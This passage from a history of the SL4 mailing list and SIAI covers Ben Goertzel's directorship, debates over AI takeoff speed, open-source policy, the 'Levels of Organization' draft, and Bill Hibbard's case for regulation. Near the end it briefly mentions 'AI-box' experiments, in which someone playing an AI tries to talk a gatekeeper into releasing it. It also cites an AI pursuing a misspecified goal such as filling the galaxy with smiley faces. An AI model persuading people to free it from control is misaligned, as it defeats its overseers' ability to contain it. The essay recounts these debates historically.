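Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who ran the company Biomind, had argued with Yudkowsky and others on SL4 years before he became SIAI's director of research in 2007. In 2008 SIAI gave a grant to help found OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI, and Goertzel's company Novamente donated software and designs it had developed since 2001. Goertzel directed the institute's work on OpenCog, and that summer a Google programme paid for 11 interns. He stepped down in 2010, after Emerson had left and SIAI had lost interest in the project.

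Goertzel's title, "Director of Research", later caused an argument. Someone writing for the institute objected to a description of him as a former SIAI researcher, saying that he had never received a salary and had long opposed the institute's ideas, and that Emerson had merely thought one of his projects worth funding. A reader answered that in that case the title was very confusing. The institute's side eventually called the title a mistake by Emerson. It had also said that SIAI appointed Goertzel to answer critics who complained about Yudkowsky's lack of academic credentials, and that the appointment had changed nothing.

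Timelines describes Goertzel's work at the institute as limited to projects related to OpenCog, which supports part of the institute's account. He does not seem to have directed Yudkowsky's research or the institute's research as a whole. But he held the title for about three years and led a project with interns and a grant, so the institute's later description of his role was too dismissive.

Yudkowsky and Goertzel got to know each other's ideas on SL4, but they were also connected in other ways. By 2002 Goertzel was an editor of the book for which Yudkowsky had written "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", and in 2003 Goertzel spoke at the conference Emerson helped to organise. The institute later attributed Goertzel's appointment to Emerson, so the conference is at least as likely as the list to have led to it.

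## How the institute's ideas were argued over on the list

SL4 belonged to Yudkowsky, not SIAI, but he used it to try out the institute's ideas. He posted drafts there, members criticized them, and he replied, often at great length.

Yudkowsky decided what was on topic as the list's owner and defended his own work as SIAI's Research Fellow. In a February 2002 notice, he called SL4 a "topic focus" list, explained the moderation, and signed with his SIAI title. The list's preference for advanced topics over "rehashing the basics" spared members from repeatedly answering the same beginners' questions, but it also gave him grounds to cut short an objection he considered elementary.

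A notice advertised SL4's first live chat, held on the Extropy Institute's server on Saturday 9 February 2002. Yudkowsky did not yet know whether a chat would need the same moderation as email. By about 2004 the room was open at all hours and much less formal than the list. According to SL4's chat page, a dozen or more people were always there and newcomers were sometimes welcome, though the person answering their questions might be a stray visitor who did not know what the Singularity was.

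### How fast AI would improve

In the autumn of 2000 Goertzel was building an AI system called Webmind at a company also called Webmind. When an SL4 member asked whether he worried about runaway AI, Goertzel replied on 1 October that he had no big concerns about AI turning evil for reasons of its own. He argued that an AI on the internet would not grow up among predators and prey, so it would have no built-in urge for aggression, and that it would succeed by being useful to people. He worried more about evil humans using it.

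Goertzel added an extract from his forthcoming book about a future society of Webminds that pay one another for good answers. He wanted to program each Webmind to be happier when those around it were happy. He saw a weakness in this, because one selfish Webmind would have an advantage in a compassionate community, and people would then introduce more selfish ones. No central authority could stop this, because nobody owns the internet. The compassionate Webminds would have to refuse to deal with selfish ones, and the selfish ones would learn to hide their selfishness. He thought Webminds might be able to rewrite their own code in a decade or so.

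Ostracism of this kind works only while no single AI is much more powerful than the rest, and Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to become that powerful. On 24 October he told the Extropians that Goertzel seemed to imagine an AI that grows more intelligent slowly and "still operates within the context of a human economy". He hoped to persuade Goertzel that a very rapid rise was more likely, or at least that it made sense to "overdesign" for one. Precautions against a rapid rise would require some extra work if AI improved slowly, but nobody would have time to add them if it improved fast. The two men had already traded comments on SL4 and were putting off a fuller discussion until each had read the other's latest documents.

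Goertzel later moved partway toward Yudkowsky's view. In *New Novamente team members sought* (Goertzel, 2002), he described his next system, Novamente, as a seed AI "capable of initiating a hard takeoff", meaning a sudden rise to superhuman intelligence. In May 2003 he predicted a "semi-hard takeoff" and did not find the prospect very reassuring. Yudkowsky's arguments may have influenced him, but so may his own work, which he had rethought from scratch after Webmind ran out of money in April 2001.

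Goertzel still rejected SIAI's conclusion years later. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (Goertzel, 2010), he summarised the institute's argument that an advanced AI without a provably Friendly design would probably improve very fast and then probably turn out to have goals at odds with human values. He thought the argument made sense if one accepted its premises, but he did not accept them. SIAI continued to plan for a fast takeoff.

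### Open source and the press

On 18 April 2001 Yudkowsky released a document called "Friendly AI" for comment. In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he wrote that it was more than twice as long as the rest of "Coding a Transhuman AI", the paper it had grown out of. The next morning the technology magazine *Wired* ran a profile of him, *Making HAL Your Pal* (McCullagh, 2001). SIAI now had the attention of programmers and journalists who had not heard of it before.

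SL4 members had already been debating whether to develop a seed AI as open source, how the public would react to the Singularity and how SIAI should handle the media. A list member named Paul pointed the Extropians to those discussions on 19 April. He did not describe the arguments. The Extropians were having much the same debate that day.

Adrian Tymes, who had built complex systems, argued on the list that Yudkowsky should publish everything, including notes detailed enough for someone else to build the AI. He said that a person working alone on something so complex would never finish, and that writing for others exposes gaps an author can miss while the plan is only in his head. Tymes had once posted a calculator for a plasma engine and noticed his mistakes only afterwards, although no reader had pointed them out. He thought the publicity made openness urgent, since the people who got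 in touch over the next few days might be able to build the system if they quickly received all the details. He put the chance that this would decide the outcome at a few per cent at best.

Others doubted that there was anything to open. Eugene Leitl, a regular critic of SIAI, sided with an anonymous commenter who had written "Call me when you have running code", and Tymes agreed. Tymes had offered to help with part of the project, but Yudkowsky had asked him to wait. Yudkowsky answered that if he burned himself out trying to get everything to everyone, nothing would ever be finished. Work on the programming language Flare could not start until SIAI had someone full-time to run it. Yudkowsky dealt with the press himself and wrote to the *Wired* reporter on the day the profile appeared. The reporter then sent an excerpt, with permission, to his own mailing list under the title *More on Singularity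 and group releases Friendly AI guidelines* (McCullagh, 2001).

The debate did not change SIAI's policy on open source. By September 2000 Yudkowsky had already turned away from it, at first because he worried about the economic fallout if people got hold of a half-developed seed AI. His critic on the Extropians list found it arrogant to assume that a small closed group would notice every mistake. In July 2001 Yudkowsky gave more practical reasons, which he said he had learned from reading Eric S. Raymond, a well-known advocate of open source:

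- Open source works best when programmers already understand what they are building. Linux, for example, was not the first version of Unix.
- A project needs running code that does something impressive before it can attract volunteers, and a general AI might require a great deal of work before it could do anything at all.
- Volunteers work in loose coordination, whereas the early stages of an AI would probably need a very close team.

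Yudkowsky was willing to open up tools that other people could use. He also thought a part-time volunteer might write a clearly separable piece of the AI, but only as a member of a closed project. SIAI launched Flare as open source that month. Yudkowsky had been planning Flare before the April debate and had delayed it for lack of staff, so the launch was probably not a concession to people such as Tymes.

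### The draft of April 2002

SL4's readers were among the first to see "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence". Yudkowsky sent the draft to an older list, probably the Singularitarian one, and copied it to SL4 on 7 April 2002. He had not yet linked to it from SIAI's main site and wanted some idea of readers' reactions before saying more. The Extropians heard about it two weeks later, from *PAPER* (Yudkowsky, 2002).

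The paper divides a mind into five levels: code, the senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. The first detailed comments arrived within hours from Ben Houston, a fourth-year student of cognitive science and neuroscience in Ottawa. Yudkowsky had written that neurons are limited to about 200 signals a second. Houston replied that this was probably the median, and that some neurons he had studied reached about 1,000. The draft also said there was no standard explanation for the feedback connections from the visual cortex, and Houston pointed to research linking them to image contrast. A later version (Yudkowsky, 2002) still refers to "200Hz biological neurons", which is defensible as a typical rate but doesn't suggest that Houston's correction had much effect.

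Goertzel objected that Yudkowsky called almost everything in the mind "perception", when psychologists generally use the word for processing signals from the outside world. This dispute reflected a disagreement about how to build an AI. Goertzel thought a mind often makes a new mathematical concept by combining the contents of older ones, without any imagery. Yudkowsky thought people first imagine abstract objects interacting, much as they imagine physical ones, and then form a concept from what they imagined. If Yudkowsky was right, an AI such as Novamente, which stored its thoughts as logical statements, lacked the machinery it needed to form concepts.

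On 13 April Yudkowsky suggested adding a paragraph to explain that sensory perception is only one kind of perception. He also agreed to clarify what he meant by a "smooth" fitness landscape, and started a list of changes, with "no guarantees" that he would find time for them. Three weeks later, in a message where he also told Goertzel "you're doing everything wrong," he accepted that he at least had to mention why his use of "perception" would confuse computer scientists.

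This promise to revise is the best evidence that an argument on SL4 affected an SIAI document, although an actual revision would be stronger evidence. The list may not deserve much of the credit, because the paper, *Levels of organization in general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2007), eventually appeared in a book that Goertzel co-edited, and he could have raised the same objections as its editor.

### Hibbard's case for regulation

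In his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Bill Hibbard (2003), a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, called SIAI's neglect of politics a fundamental error. "Creating Friendly AI", SIAI's main text on Friendly AI, predicted that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". It also argued that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to make AI safe. Hibbard argued that corporations would build AIs for profit and governments would build them for power, and that only a strong public movement could force them to protect everyone else. He added that SIAI had left crucial terms in its guidelines undefined, so a rich organisation could interpret them however it liked.

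Yudkowsky answered within about a day, on SL4 and a separate list about general AI. He thought the main danger was an accident. He argued that nobody could use a powerful AI for selfish ends without understanding how to give it values, and he found it hard to believe that anyone who understood this would want to do something "so small and mean". People without that understanding would lose control of whatever they built, so anyone fighting over an AI's values was "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He also thought rules would not help, because he could not write any that would protect researchers who did not understand the problem well enough to write the rules themselves.

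Goertzel thought the two sides differed mainly over the speed of takeoff, the question he and Yudkowsky had argued about in 2000. In his view, regulation and peer review could help if AI arrived gradually, but there might be no time for them if it arrived suddenly. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in his reply, saying he might treat the matter as "ordinary politics" if powerful organisations owned AIs that could not rapidly improve themselves.

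Hibbard expected a gradual takeoff. He wrote in a long message on 26 May that the first intelligent machines could be decades away, and that the Singularity would come years or decades after them. He did not want regulation yet, because it would only hinder experiments that were nowhere near real intelligence. Later, designers would have to prove to regulators that their systems were safe. Members had objected that government employees were too stupid to judge AI designs, and he reminded them that the government had employed the scientists of the Manhattan Project. He answered the worry that rules would hold back only those who obeyed them by arguing that a secret project would struggle to hide its large computers and skilled staff. He had no good answer for countries that refused to regulate, which he called "a disturbing problem".

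Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation that would make a safe Singularity more likely. Hibbard gave no example. He replied that his case rested on the high probability of unsafe AI without regulation, and that he did not claim to have all the answers about how to regulate. On 29 May Yudkowsky wrote that Congress "is not capable of understanding how little it knows", and that this made it dangerous. The remark survives in a short excerpt on Hibbard's website, so its harsh tone may partly reflect what Hibbard chose to keep. In his later paper *Open Source AI*, Hibbard complained that SIAI's leader had "expressed contempt for public opinion".

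Yudkowsky conceded to Hibbard that "Creating Friendly AI" was "confessedly incomplete" and found it alarming that he could not yet specify the whole path to a Friendly AI, but he said he was already working on it. SIAI later adopted a newer theory called Collective Volition, though there is no evidence that Hibbard's criticism prompted it. Hibbard was dissatisfied with the politics of that theory too, and wrote a separate critique of it.

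A further exchange in June 2006 had even less effect. Yudkowsky posted drafts of two book chapters to SL4 and asked readers to report any "gross mistakes". One chapter used Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train AIs to value human happiness as an example of how a plan could fail, because the AI might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard, who had since abandoned the version Yudkowsky quoted, responded on SL4 and several other lists and asked him to cite a newer paper. Yudkowsky kept the example, although Hibbard also argued in *Reply to AIRisk* that it contradicted itself, since an AI clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a human face.

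### Critics the list kept and critics it lacked

SIAI got free expert criticism from SL4. Few organisations with one researcher could have had a neuroscience student check a draft overnight, or a rival AI designer dispute the draft line by line for a month. One objection is that a list moderated by the institute's founder will gradually lose the people who disagree with him.

Hibbard's remark that most SL4 members opposed regulation seems to support this. It was one opponent's impression, though he could point to members' resistance to regulation in an earlier discussion of testimony before a congressional committee. But their opposition can be explained without moderation, since SL4 had split off from the Extropians, many of whom were libertarians and distrusted government before they joined SL4.

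Yudkowsky also let his opponents say a great deal. Hibbard argued at length for regulation under the subject line "SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis". Goertzel used SL4 to recruit for Novamente, telling members it was considerably further along than Yudkowsky's project. He hoped to find another five to ten excellent people, when SIAI had barely begun looking for its own programmers. In 2011, a former reader complained that SL4 had been repetitive and had too little moderation.

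The list's subject probably narrowed the range of opinion more than its owner did. Goertzel and Hibbard both expected machines to surpass human intelligence, and they argued with Yudkowsky about how soon and how fast that would happen, and under whose control. People who thought the project was worthless speculation, as Leitl did, had little reason to join a list for those who took such ideas calmly. SIAI therefore got good criticism of its plans on SL4, but much less criticism of the assumptions behind them.

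### The end of the list

SL4 was getting busier when its members took up live chat, two years after the list began. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* instead describes the list as starting to die down at about that time, "after a couple years". Goertzel's appeal for recruits in February 2002 is message 3,048 in the archive. If the archive counts from the first email, the numbers on three later messages give a rough idea of the traffic.

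| Period | Messages a month, on average |
|---|---|
| February 2000 to February 2002 | about 120 |
| February 2002 to May 2004 | about 210 |
| May 2004 to September 2005 | about 230 |
| September 2005 to December 2009 | about 170 |

The member may be remembering their own drift from the list to the chat room. The real decline came after 2005, and the average for the last period probably combines a busy start with a very quiet end.

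By then Yudkowsky was writing elsewhere. In 2006 he began posting on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with Robin Hanson, and in 2009 he and others started LessWrong, a community site where any member could post. Anyone could read a blog without subscribing, and one SL4 subscriber chose to comment on Overcoming Bias because he expected that many potential readers would not bother to join SL4.

SIAI's recruitment also moved to LessWrong. Anna Salamon, who worked at the institute, wrote the December 2009 call for visiting fellows as a LessWrong post, and SL4 got only McCabe's copy. According to *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, 15 "Less Wrongers" had spent the previous summer working together in a house in Santa Clara under SIAI's auspices, and new fellows might improve the LessWrong wiki or write posts for the site.

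On 13 March 2011 a member proposed formally closing SL4, which he described as long defunct. The few people who responded disagreed. In a second email he compared the list with its successors and found LessWrong roughly a thousand times more active. After that he saw only spam on SL4, and he unsubscribed. No date for a formal closure is known, so spring 2011 is the best date for the end of SL4 as a working list.

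Former members were more concerned about losing the old messages. They wanted to keep linking to messages such as Wei Dai's exchanges with Yudkowsky and Justin Corwin's reports on his "AI-box" experiments, in which one person plays an AI and tries to talk another into letting it out. Dai offered to put the archive on Google Groups if someone could send him the original mail files. A copy generated in July 2013 is now on his website.

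The argument with Hibbard continued on LessWrong. In April 2012 the institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, began a written debate with him. It appeared on the site in July as *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012).
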